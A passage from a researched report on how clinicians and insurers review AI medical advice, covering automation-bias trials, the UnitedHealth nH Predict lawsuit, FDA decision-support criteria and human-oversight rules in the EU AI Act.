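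An easier remedy is to have clinicians write down their own diagnosis before they see the advice. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports on research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. These results favour deciding first, but writing down a diagnosis takes time on every case, including the many in which the advice is right. Doctors who have committed to a diagnosis may also be less willing to change it when the software offers a better one.

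The format of an explanation may also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats in radiology and found that radiologists did best when the model's output included step-by-step reasoning. But better overall accuracy does not guarantee better detection of errors, because if the model is usually right, an explanation that makes every answer more convincing will raise average accuracy while making the wrong answers harder to reject.

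None of these aids shows the reviewer what information the software lacked. A recommendation could come with a list of missing inputs, such as a current medication list or today's examination findings. This would direct the doctor to the patient instead of back to the same record. When data are incomplete, such a list might work better than a confidence rating, but it would need its own trial, and it could not flag missing information that the record has no place for.

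### Good advice that doctors don't use

Reviewers also reject or ignore correct advice, as clinicians in Nairobi often did with AI Consult's red alerts. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found something similar with 50 American physicians in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomly gave half the physicians access to a language model as well as the usual reference sources, and gave everyone an hour for up to six vignettes.

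The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians would have done better on these cases by copying its answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* presents these scores as sobering for those who expect people and AI to do better together.

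But some physicians may never have seen answers as good as those the model gave when tested alone, because they wrote their own questions, while the researchers prepared the prompt for that test. A habit of copying the model would also have served the doctors in Pakistan badly. Goh and colleagues measured the benefit physicians would have gained by deferring to good advice, and the planted-error trials measured the harm of deferring to bad advice. A doctor who does not know whether the advice is good cannot simply decide to defer more or less.

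Doctors in a busy department may not open the advice at all. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports a four-week study of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, in a large hospital's emergency department. The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the system and one without. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events.

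Use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Within each shift, the odds that a doctor opened it fell by 28% with every additional hour at work. If half of the doctors used it at the start of a shift and the odds fell at that rate throughout, about 21% would use it after four hours and 7% after eight.

Doctors used the system less as a shift went on, and less in the fourth week of the study than in the first. Yesil attributes the fall over the whole study to tiredness during shifts, but doctors worked early and late hours in every week, so tiredness at the end of a shift does not explain it. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients it was worth opening the system for. Their odds of using it were about three times as high when the case involved a radiology consultation. The decline within shifts might also have causes other than fatigue, such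 as a waiting room that fills up during the day.

It is also unclear how much patients lost. Length of stay averaged 4.9 hours in both units, and consultations were about nine minutes shorter in the unit with the system, a difference that could be due to chance. Appropriate advice may add nothing to what the doctor already intended to do. Still, the system was least likely to be open when doctors were tired, which is when it might have helped them avoid a mistake.

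Running the software automatically, as Penda did with AI Consult, would solve the problem of doctors not opening it. But a doctor eight hours into a shift might then dismiss the advice unread or accept it unchecked. The planted-error trials do not show which is more likely, because their participants had only a handful of cases and time set aside to think about them.

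## An insurer's forecast of how long patients need nursing-home care

Former patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over nH Predict, software that forecasts how long someone leaving hospital will need care in a skilled nursing facility (a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation). They allege that UnitedHealth let the forecast decide when to stop paying, and that its reviewers risked their jobs if they rejected it. Clinicians in the planted-error trials faced no such risk. The company says the tool is only a guide and that doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient.

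The tool belongs to naviHealth, which reviews care after hospital stays for UnitedHealth's own plans and for other insurers. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that sold the care-management score based on cost, bought naviHealth in 2020. The company renamed naviHealth Home & Community Care in 2024, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

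The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, so the insurer keeps what it does not spend on care. In traditional Medicare in 2022, a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650 on average and 30 days of home visits cost $1,907, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. A Medicare Advantage insurer must cover whatever traditional Medicare covers, but it can review whether a patient qualifies, both before admission and during the stay.

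### What goes into the forecast

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool estimates how long the patient will stay, how much therapy they will need, how far they will recover, how likely they are to return to hospital and how much help they will need afterwards. It also shows where similar patients went next.

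Less is known about the tool's inputs. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), drawing on reporting by the health news outlet STAT, lists diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. The plaintiffs write that the tool compares these with the records of six million past patients. UnitedHealth denied the whole paragraph that contained this list without specifying which parts were wrong.

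A forecast based on similar patients is presumably close to their typical stay. Suppose the tool forecasts 17 days for each of 100 patients, and 50 of them are ready to leave by then. The forecast is about as good as it could be, but an insurer that stopped paying on day 17 would end coverage too early for the other 50.

The length of past stays is also only a stand-in for how much care patients needed. If an earlier patient went home on day 14 because the insurer stopped paying, the records show a 14-day stay, and a model trained on them would treat 14 days as enough. If insurers then followed the model's forecasts, they would add more short stays to the data used to train the next version. Whether naviHealth corrects for this is not public.

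Some needs may be missing from the forecast's inputs. Frank Perry, one of the plaintiffs, had suffered repeated falls and head injuries. When his coverage ended in December 2023, he had not yet practised climbing stairs, could not reach his apartment and had to stay in a hotel. A field for "living situation" might record that a patient lives with his wife, but not that his home has stairs or that she is too ill to lift him.

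A forecast made on admission also cannot account for later setbacks, such as an infection in the second week, unless somebody updates it. Recovery can also stall for a reason that is clear from the start. Glennette Kell had a metal frame holding her leg rigid and could not walk until surgeons removed it. Her doctor had planned about three months of care, but UnitedHealth gave notice after two weeks.

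These are the plaintiffs' accounts, and they do not prove that the forecast caused either decision. Medicare's rules may partly explain the decisions. Medicare pays for a skilled nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled care every day and can practically get it only there. A man who cannot climb his stairs may be unsafe at home and still not meet those conditions. Perry appealed to an independent reviewer, who sided with UnitedHealth.

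The forecast can also help staff find such problems. According to UnitedHealth Group, an expected discharge date gives staff time to arrange home care, order safety equipment or plan for the patient to live elsewhere. Staff who used a 17-day forecast this way would ask about the stairs on day 5.

### The evidence on each side

STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth disciplined and fired employees who departed from the forecast. The company denies both allegations.

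UnitedHealth says nH Predict plays a smaller role. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, work with patients and facilities. They can approve care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that a patient qualifies, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. The company says these directors do not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators do use the forecast to help set the date of the next review, though UnitedHealth says the schedule is up to their clinical judgment.

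The Senate subcommittee's staff examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from three large insurers, including UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm. They found that UnitedHealthcare had become much stricter about covering care after a hospital stay, while its coverage decisions overall had hardly changed.

| Share of requests UnitedHealthcare denied | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Admission to a skilled nursing facility | 1.4% | 12.6% |
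| All facility care after hospital | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |

NaviHealth also managed admissions to skilled nursing facilities for UnitedHealthcare for its first full year in 2022. A company presentation from that January described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was mistaken if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions.

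The timing suggests that the tool played a part, but a new contractor brings new staff, training and procedures as well as new software. Later figures are also evidence against the tool being the main cause. UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict in any part of admission reviews in May 2023. Yet in June 2024 UnitedHealthcare denied 12.9% of requests for skilled nursing facilities, according to a letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). If the company's date is right, the denial rate stayed high without the tool. The company may still have denied too much care, which was the subcommittee staff's main concern. They called the pattern troubling whether software or people had produced it.

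These figures also concern admission, whereas most of the lawsuit is about when coverage ends. In one example from the subcommittee staff, nH Predict forecast in June 2019 that a patient would need 16.6 days in a facility, and the patient's lawyer said that naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. UnitedHealth says it was not yet using the tool for its own plans at that time, so this patient probably had a different insurer.

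The match is consistent with both the plaintiffs' account and the company's. If the forecast sets the review date, and a doctor then finds that the patient no longer qualifies, coverage will end near the forecast date. A better test would compare thousands of forecasts with the dates coverage ended, and look at patients whose condition had clearly worsened after the forecast. If their coverage also ended near the forecast date, it would be hard to argue that the reviews were individual.

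### How a forecast becomes a decision

A target of 1% makes more sense as an average across patients than as a limit for each one, since 1% of a 17-day stay is about four hours. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients, each with a forecast of 17 days, or 340 days in total. The target allows 3.4 extra days for the whole group. If one patient gets pneumonia and needs another week, the coordinator misses the target unless other patients leave earlier than forecast.

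A coordinator in that position cannot deny care, but can approve more days, which counts against the target, or refer the case to a physician. Referral passes the responsibility to the physician, and the coordinator can truthfully say that a physician decided. The physician then reviews the patient's clinical information, which may not include the wife's illness.

Managers can put pressure on the doctors as well. The subcommittee staff describe a 2022 email exchange at CVS, another of the insurers, about reducing "unnecessary" referrals to doctors. By the staff's reading, the exchange tied the effort's success to how often the doctors denied requests. Under such a measure, a doctor's approval suggests that the referral was unnecessary.

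Workload also matters, because a doctor can quickly agree with a file that supports discharge, while disagreeing may mean phoning the facility, reading the therapist's notes and writing a justification. There are 122 medical directors for about 2,000 coordinators, or around 16 coordinators per doctor, though this does not show how many cases a doctor reviews in a day. Automation bias could also push a reviewer towards agreeing to discharge, even without any target.

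UnitedHealth has tested other software that affected reviewers' decisions. In 2021 an internal committee learned that a model for sorting requests had led to faster reviews and more denials. According to the minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be true, and finding such evidence is a legitimate use of software. But to know whether the new denials were right, the committee would also have needed to check whether the faster reviews had missed evidence in the patient's favour.

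The subcommittee staff warned that nurses and doctors might face pressure to "rubber-stamp" recommendations even where software can only approve requests. A reviewer who sees that the software did not approve a request can take this as a hint to deny it. CVS told the subcommittee that its reviewers could see such results but were not instructed to consult them.

### The 90% figure

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) pointed out that the claim was spreading on social media as breaking news in September 2026, nearly three years after the lawsuit began.

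The figure is a claimed rate of reversals on appeal, not a measurement of the tool. Later in the complaint, the plaintiffs say that patients who appeal get more than 90% of denials reversed. They say this "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning they believe it but have not proved it. UnitedHealth Group responds in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the number seems to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market.

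Better data on appeals come from a later study by the inspector general of the US health department, which examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that the insurers denied 12% of requests, that patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and that the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. For appealed denials by naviHealth, the reversal rate was 97%.

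Out of 1,000 requests, then, the insurers denied 120. Patients appealed about 22 of these denials and won about 20 or 21. Nobody appealed the other 98, so the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 17%, if all 98 were correct, to 99%, if all 98 were wrong. The reversal rate alone cannot narrow that range, because people who appeal are more likely to have a strong case, a determined family or a hospital that knows the rules. An appeal may also succeed because it includes a document that the first reviewer never received.

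An audit of randomly chosen denials avoids this problem. The inspector general examined a sample of denied requests from 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. That is far below 90%, but the sample covered all kinds of care, and denials of nursing-home care were among the most likely to be wrong, so the rate for them could well be higher.

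These numbers are counts of coverage decisions, so they do not measure the accuracy of nH Predict. The company says its doctors make those decisions without the tool, and the inspector general's figures concern admission, not length of stay. To measure the tool's error, researchers would have to compare its forecasts with the number of days each patient turned out to need, and include forecasts that were too long, which no patient appeals.

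The plaintiffs' estimate of the appeal rate, 0.2%, is also weak because it comes from a study of 2021 Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mostly cover people too young for Medicare. The inspector general's figure is 18%. Even at that rate, more than four in five denials go unchallenged, and an insurer that loses nearly every appeal has good reason to examine those denials.

### Appeals as a late check

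A successful appeal can come too late to prevent harm. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, reports in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that appeals over admission took six days on average, and 17% took ten days or more. Many patients wait for the decision in a hospital bed.

Darlene Buckner, who had just had open-heart surgery, won her appeal in a day, but she had already gone home. She needed a new referral and did not reach a nursing facility until five days after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that her condition worsened in the meantime. She was back in hospital within two weeks.

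Once a patient is in a facility, the insurer can review the stay repeatedly. Kell's coverage was due to end on 16 September 2023. An independent reviewer restored it on 27 September, but UnitedHealth had sent a new denial the day before. She lost her next appeal and paid about $10,000 to stay. The plaintiffs say the repeated denials are meant to wear patients down, which UnitedHealth denies. Some repetition is unavoidable because a patient who needed care on the 16th may not need it three weeks later, but Kell's metal frame was still in place.

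While an appeal is pending, a patient has to choose between going home and risking a large bill. The family of Gene Lokken, who was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle, paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for a year, which few families could afford. Carol Clemens went home after losing her appeal, fell three days later and then had a brain bleed. No one can know whether a longer stay would have prevented the fall.

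Reviewers upheld several of the plaintiffs' denials on appeal. A successful appeal restores coverage only for the person who appealed, and does not change the forecast, or any target based on it, for the next patient.

### The lawsuit in late 2026

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care, and the court will consider whether the company kept that promise. The court will therefore not decide whether nH Predict is accurate or whether each patient deserved more days of care.

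The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the exchange of evidence at first to the named plaintiffs. Its *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and its AI Review Board's oversight. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors. Those records are the most likely to show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to staff who missed it. The company can keep the source code and underlying data private.

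The court said it was not deciding whether UnitedHealth uses the tool to make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth still denied the central allegations in its September 2026 answer. The court had not certified a class by then, so the plaintiffs could not yet represent other members.

### Rules on who decides and on what basis

Medicare tightened its rules for these insurers from January 2024. After a hospital stay, an insurer may now refuse care in a particular setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting. It may use its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. In a memo that February, Medicare's administrators applied the rules to algorithms. Insurers may use software to predict a length of stay, but they cannot end coverage on the prediction alone. They must first reassess the patient and base the decision on the patient's history,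 doctors' recommendations and clinical notes.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Software used in the review must take account of the patient's own circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. But federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, as it overrode most of the Minnesota claims, so California's law probably gives little protection to patients like Perry. It matters more for people with state-regulated private insurance.

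Both sets of rules forbid insurers from letting a forecast alone decide coverage. UnitedHealth says it has never done so. A company could comply on paper by having a doctor sign every denial, but the rules offer less protection when the doctor has little time or a coordinator's job evaluation depends on the forecast. The subcommittee staff recommended that Medicare expand its regulations to keep predictive software from unduly influencing reviewers.

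Regulators would also need data to enforce such a rule. The inspector general recommended that Medicare regularly collect information on each request, including the type of care and the contractor that reviewed it. Medicare could then see which contractors deny requests unusually often. It would also have to collect the forecasts to find out whether coverage tends to end on the forecast date.

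## US and EU rules for software that only advises

In the United States, decision-support software that only advises can be exempt from medical device regulation. Its maker does not need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it if the software uses only certain kinds of data and advises a health professional who can check the reasons for its advice. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, regulates high-risk medical AI and requires makers to design it so that people can oversee it. Both laws rely on a person to review the advice, but neither specifies how often that person must catch a mistake.

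### The four criteria in US law

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a software function is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains these criteria with dozens of examples.

| Criterion | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from sensors | Reads one potassium result from the record | Analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings |
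| It displays, analyses or prints medical information about the patient, or general information such as guidelines | Reads diagnoses and discharge summaries | Interprets a patient's genetic sequence |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient to take |
| It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software | Shows how the patient matches a published guideline | Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without disclosing its inputs |

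In each case, the test is what the maker intends the software to do. A function that fails any criterion is a device and often needs FDA review before sale. Congress also let the health secretary bring excluded software back under regulation by issuing an order finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

Similar programs can be classified differently under the criterion on data. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses those readings is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between medical information and patterns.

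The FDA lists warnings about drug interactions and allergies among the functions that can meet the criteria. It is less certain that a hard stop, meaning a block with no override, can meet them. The guidance does not discuss such blocks, but the FDA says that exempt software must not replace or direct the professional's judgment, and a hard stop comes close to doing that.

The guidance is not binding, and a maker may satisfy the law in another way. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January. The agency calls the change a minor correction. The revision removed mentions of time-critical decisions from passages about the criterion on recommendations, but urgency still counts against software under the criterion on independent review, so urgent uses remain regulated.

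### What a reviewer needs to see

The FDA describes a program that could meet the criterion on independent review. The program reads the record of a patient with end-stage renal disease and lists treatment options from practice guidelines. Its maker states who should use it and for which patients. The maker also states what information the program needs, how staff should obtain it and what quality it must meet. A doctor could then see, for instance, that a tool for adults does not suit a child.

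The maker also describes in plain language how it developed and validated the program. For a statistical model, this means describing the results of any validation studies and the data, so that doctors can judge whether the patients resembled their own. The description should mention any groups in which the model is untested or its performance varied widely.

Finally, the output shows how this patient's details match the guideline and whether any expected information was missing. The FDA recommends that software also point out corrupted or unexpected values. Such warnings could prompt a doctor to go back to the patient when data are incomplete, but they cannot cover facts the record has no field for.

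The maker may put most of this information in the labelling, which can be a manual that ward staff never open. Only the patient-specific details, including the missing data, have to appear with the recommendation. Putting everything on the screen would not be much better, because it could overload users, which the FDA warns against.

The agency's list of disclosures also does not expressly include the outcome a model was trained to predict, which is what doctors most needed to know about the care-management score. A good summary of the method would state that outcome, but a maker could describe its data and validation results without explaining its choice of outcome.

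Software trained on a large dataset can still count as a device if its maker discloses too little about it. In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA considers it a device because the maker does not adequately disclose which information the program takes from the record, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

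### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

The FDA interprets the criterion on recommendations as covering software that offers options, so a program that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment fails it. Under the January 2026 guidance, however, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such a program is still legally a device, so the agency could regulate it later without a change in the law.

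The guidance pairs examples of this leniency with similar programs that the agency will continue to regulate.

| Task | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA continues to regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours |
| Back pain | Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
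| Lung transplant | Estimates the risk of death within 90 days and one year of surgery | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |
| Infection | Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Does the same but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

Both heart disease programs use the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for heart strain. If the software gives a 58-year-old smoker a high long-term risk, the doctor can repeat the blood pressure reading, look up the guideline and discuss treatment at the next visit. If the software instead predicts the risk of a heart attack by tomorrow, the doctor has to decide now whether to send the patient home. If that estimate is wrongly low, the patient could die before anyone has checked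 it.

In the back pain example, the software chooses between conservative treatment, such as exercise, and referral to a spine surgeon. If it wrongly refers a patient with chronic pain, the surgeon will examine the patient before operating and may catch the error. A patient who has just been in a car crash may have an unstable spine, and a wrong recommendation could lead to permanent injury within hours.

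The FDA gives two reasons for treating urgent decisions more strictly: a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice, and automation bias increases under time pressure. Its only citation for the second reason is a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. The claim is plausible, but the planted-error trials found the bias even among physicians who had time set aside for the task.

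Whether the agency exempts software also depends on how urgent the patient's problem is, which can differ from how rushed the clinician is. The agency's examples of exempt software describe a professional who "is expected to have sufficient time and training". A doctor who sees 30 patients with chronic conditions in a day may have less time to check a recommendation than an intensive care specialist with one unstable patient.

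The leniency towards single recommendations is sensible because, when only one treatment is suitable, adding two bad ones would not help anyone. But the software can judge suitability only from the information it has. In the antibiotic example, the listed inputs do not include allergies or other medications, though the example is presumably only a sketch. Suppose such a program recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a woman whose warfarin prescription is on file at another hospital. The drug may be the only appropriate one according to the record the program has, yet still be dangerous for her. A list of three antibiotics would at least prompt the doctor to ask why one is better than another.

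The FDA's examples of regulated medical devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. Such software counts as a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. The FDA does not name products, so the example does not settle the status of any particular model, but a sepsis alert is clearly not exempt just because a nurse has to act on it.

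But FDA device review would probably not have prevented the dispute at St. Rose, because the agency reviews a product and the uses its maker claims for it, not the protocol that a hospital attaches to an alert.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The current text of Article 14 of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Broadly, medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A maker can build them into the product or specify measures for the hospital to carry out.

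Under the article, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly if it gives recommendations. Awareness is a modest goal, and AI training did not prevent the bias among the physicians in Pakistan.

The article is more concrete about overriding and stopping a system. The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. A hard stop with no exceptions would be hard to reconcile with this. The overseer must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This would allow interventions such as Michigan Medicine's suspension of its sepsis alerts in April 2020.

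These powers belong to whoever the hospital assigns to oversee the system, who might be the doctors who receive the advice or a committee that meets once a month. A nurse in Hart's position could work with a system that complies with Article 14 and still have no authority to reject its recommendation. The article has a stricter rule, which does not cover medical AI, for some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

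Article 14 does not yet apply to medical AI. Under the 2026 amendment, the rules for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, start on 2 December 2027. All of the original Act's rules would have applied by August 2027, according to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which attributes the need for changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

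The requirements could change again before 2028. The industry association MedTech Europe notes in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) that medical technology remains subject to both the AI Act and the EU's device regulations. The amending law lets the European Commission limit specific AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection. The Commission has also proposed a revision that would make the device regulations the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

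### Does the law assume a review that may not happen?

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers often respond to the weaknesses of algorithms by adding a person to the process without checking whether that person can do the job. They call this a trap because people and machines working together can make errors that neither would make alone. They also describe reviewers who approve everything, defer too much to the machine, or lose the skills they need to judge its output.

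Crootof and colleagues say the Cures Act also encourages makers to keep a person involved to avoid the cost of FDA review. Their example is Sepsis Watch, an alert system developed at Duke University, whose developers worked with regulatory officials to make sure it qualified as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. A sepsis alert would be unlikely to qualify under the FDA's current guidance, which has narrowed this route for urgent uses but left it open for less urgent software. Crootof and colleagues also point out that the Act requires only that the designer intend a person to review the advice, so nobody has to show that the person does.

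A reviewer can also take the blame without having much control. Today a doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis from software is more likely to be liable than the developer, though the law is still unsettled. Crootof and colleagues cite the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who absorb the legal and moral impact of a failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a collision. Putting liability on doctors gives developers a reason to leave the final decision to a doctor, even if the doctor has no good way to check the advice.

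Outside pressure can weaken a doctor's review of what software recommends. Many US doctors and pharmacists have to consult a score called NarxCare before they prescribe or dispense opioids and other controlled drugs. Its maker says the score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis, and in theory the doctor is free to reject it. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, so refusing the patient may be safer for the doctor's career. Researchers worry that the software wrongly flags cancer patients as people who go from doctor to doctor for drugs.

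There is a good case for lighter rules where a professional can actually check the advice. A pharmacist can compare an interaction warning with the drug's official label in a minute or two. Hospitals also need to correct such warnings quickly, and if the FDA had to review every change, a fault like the one in Shanghai's rule for nasal sprays might affect patients for longer. FDA clearance also doesn't guarantee that a product is useful, as UC Davis found with the BioButton.

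This argument is strongest for software that applies a published rule to facts the reviewer can see. It is weaker when the reviewer would have to reconstruct a statistical model's reasoning, or when the record lacks the decisive fact. The FDA's criterion covers the first problem reasonably well. Missing facts are harder to regulate, because even if the maker discloses everything the software used, the reviewer may not know what was missing.

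Crootof and colleagues want regulators to state why a person is involved and then regulate the person and machine as one system. They do not argue that people or algorithms should always make the decision. Their most detailed example is US railway rules, which require designers of automatic train-stopping systems to allow for operators' limited memory and attention, and to keep the operator involved for at least 30 minutes at a time. Companies must also record how well they expect people to perform, so they can later compare this with actual performance.

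Makers of medical software could do something similar. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests to show that professionals can review the basis of the advice. If the tests included deliberately wrong recommendations, as the planted-error trials did, the maker would learn what share of the errors reviewers catch. The tests would also need to include patients whose records omit something important.

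Crootof and colleagues also criticised the EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act because it placed no direct duty on organisations to support the people who oversee the AI they use. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring those organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It does not set a minimum time for each review or a maximum number of cases.

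### AMIA's four kinds of oversight

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for people who work with health data and software, describes decision support that goes through a clinician as generally lower-risk. Its *Proposed Policy Positions* call for the strictest regulation of systems that act on patient data by themselves. But AMIA also writes that "clinician checks output" is not enough, because clinicians have limited information during a visit and years of medical training do not teach them how algorithms work.

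AMIA therefore wants people involved at four points. Clinicians and patients help design the software, clinicians decide whether to accept its advice, and the institution decides which tools to approve and on what evidence. After launch, somebody monitors the tool's performance and takes responsibility when the model changes. Institutional approval and monitoring after launch would let a hospital find faults that no single clinician could notice, such as the bias in the care-management score.

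AMIA also wants drug-style labels that list indications and contraindications, and it wants people, not only a second AI, to review explanations. By that standard, a hospital could not rely on the red, amber and green ratings from three language models as its only check, even though physicians in one trial did better with them. The association prefers federal law to state rules, which might place conflicting requirements on the same tool. It does not specify how much time or staff its proposals would take, and a small hospital might struggle to monitor dozens of tools.

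### Who learns about wrong advice

Advice-only status also affects whether harm must be reported. Medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries connected with their products to the FDA. Makers of software outside the device definition do not have that duty, so hospitals may not learn that a tool has already given dangerous advice elsewhere.

ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates problems with medical technology, says no central system tracks how often AI tools in healthcare give wrong output or how often that output reaches patients. In August 2026 it extended its Problem Reporting Network, which dates from 1972, to errors involving AI. Anyone working in healthcare can report a problem confidentially, including one that staff caught in time. ECRI investigates, shares its findings with the person who reported the problem, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators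 if there is a safety risk.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 34% had not. The other 35% were unsure, although many of the respondents are responsible for finding such errors. Eleven people, about 9%, said an error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey is too small to show how common errors are, and people who had seen one may have been more likely to respond.

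Voluntary reports will miss many errors, as they did in the Nairobi clinics, because someone has to recognise the advice as wrong before reporting it. Errors of omission are especially hard to report, since there may be no output to complain about. A reporting network is better for finding new kinds of failure than for measuring how often they occur.

A hospital also needs to work out why a failure happened. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting the morbidity and mortality conference, where surgeons discuss what went wrong in a case without assigning personal blame. The clinician would record what the AI was given, what it produced, what it should have produced and what staff did next. Investigators would add the model version and computer logs where they could. Each review would end with a remedy, a deadline and a person responsible.

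For each failure, the reviewers would describe the condition that exposed it, how the software or workflow created the risk, how it affected care, and what should change. In one example, an older patient who takes warfarin needs an antibiotic for a urinary infection. The AI recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole without accounting for its interaction with warfarin, the same interaction as in the Philadelphia trial. The proposed remedies include a fixed-rule interaction check, an alternative antibiotic and a pharmacist's review. The check would have to allow exceptions, or it could cause the same delays that ended that trial.

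In another example, a patient's medication history is incomplete, and a pill bottle from elsewhere says to take methotrexate every day. Doctors often prescribe this drug once a week, and taking it daily by mistake can be fatal. The AI accepts the label. A review of the model alone might recommend a better prompt, but Mui and colleagues also suggest that staff verify the medication list, which would address the missing information.

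The evidence for this method is thin. Two reviewers classified five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors. Real cases would be harder to classify because of missing logs and disagreement about whether the AI contributed at all. Mui and colleagues sensibly treat missing logs as a fault that the hospital should correct. Better logs might have shown whether the clinician in Nairobi saw the red alerts for the infant who died.

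## Systems that act without prior approval

An approval step delays correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. In a few places, software now acts first and people review its decisions, or a sample of them, afterwards. At a hospital group in New Jersey, a risk score triggers alerts to emergency staff. Utah is testing AI that prescribes, and insulin pumps have adjusted doses automatically for years.

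### Automatic calls to rapid response teams

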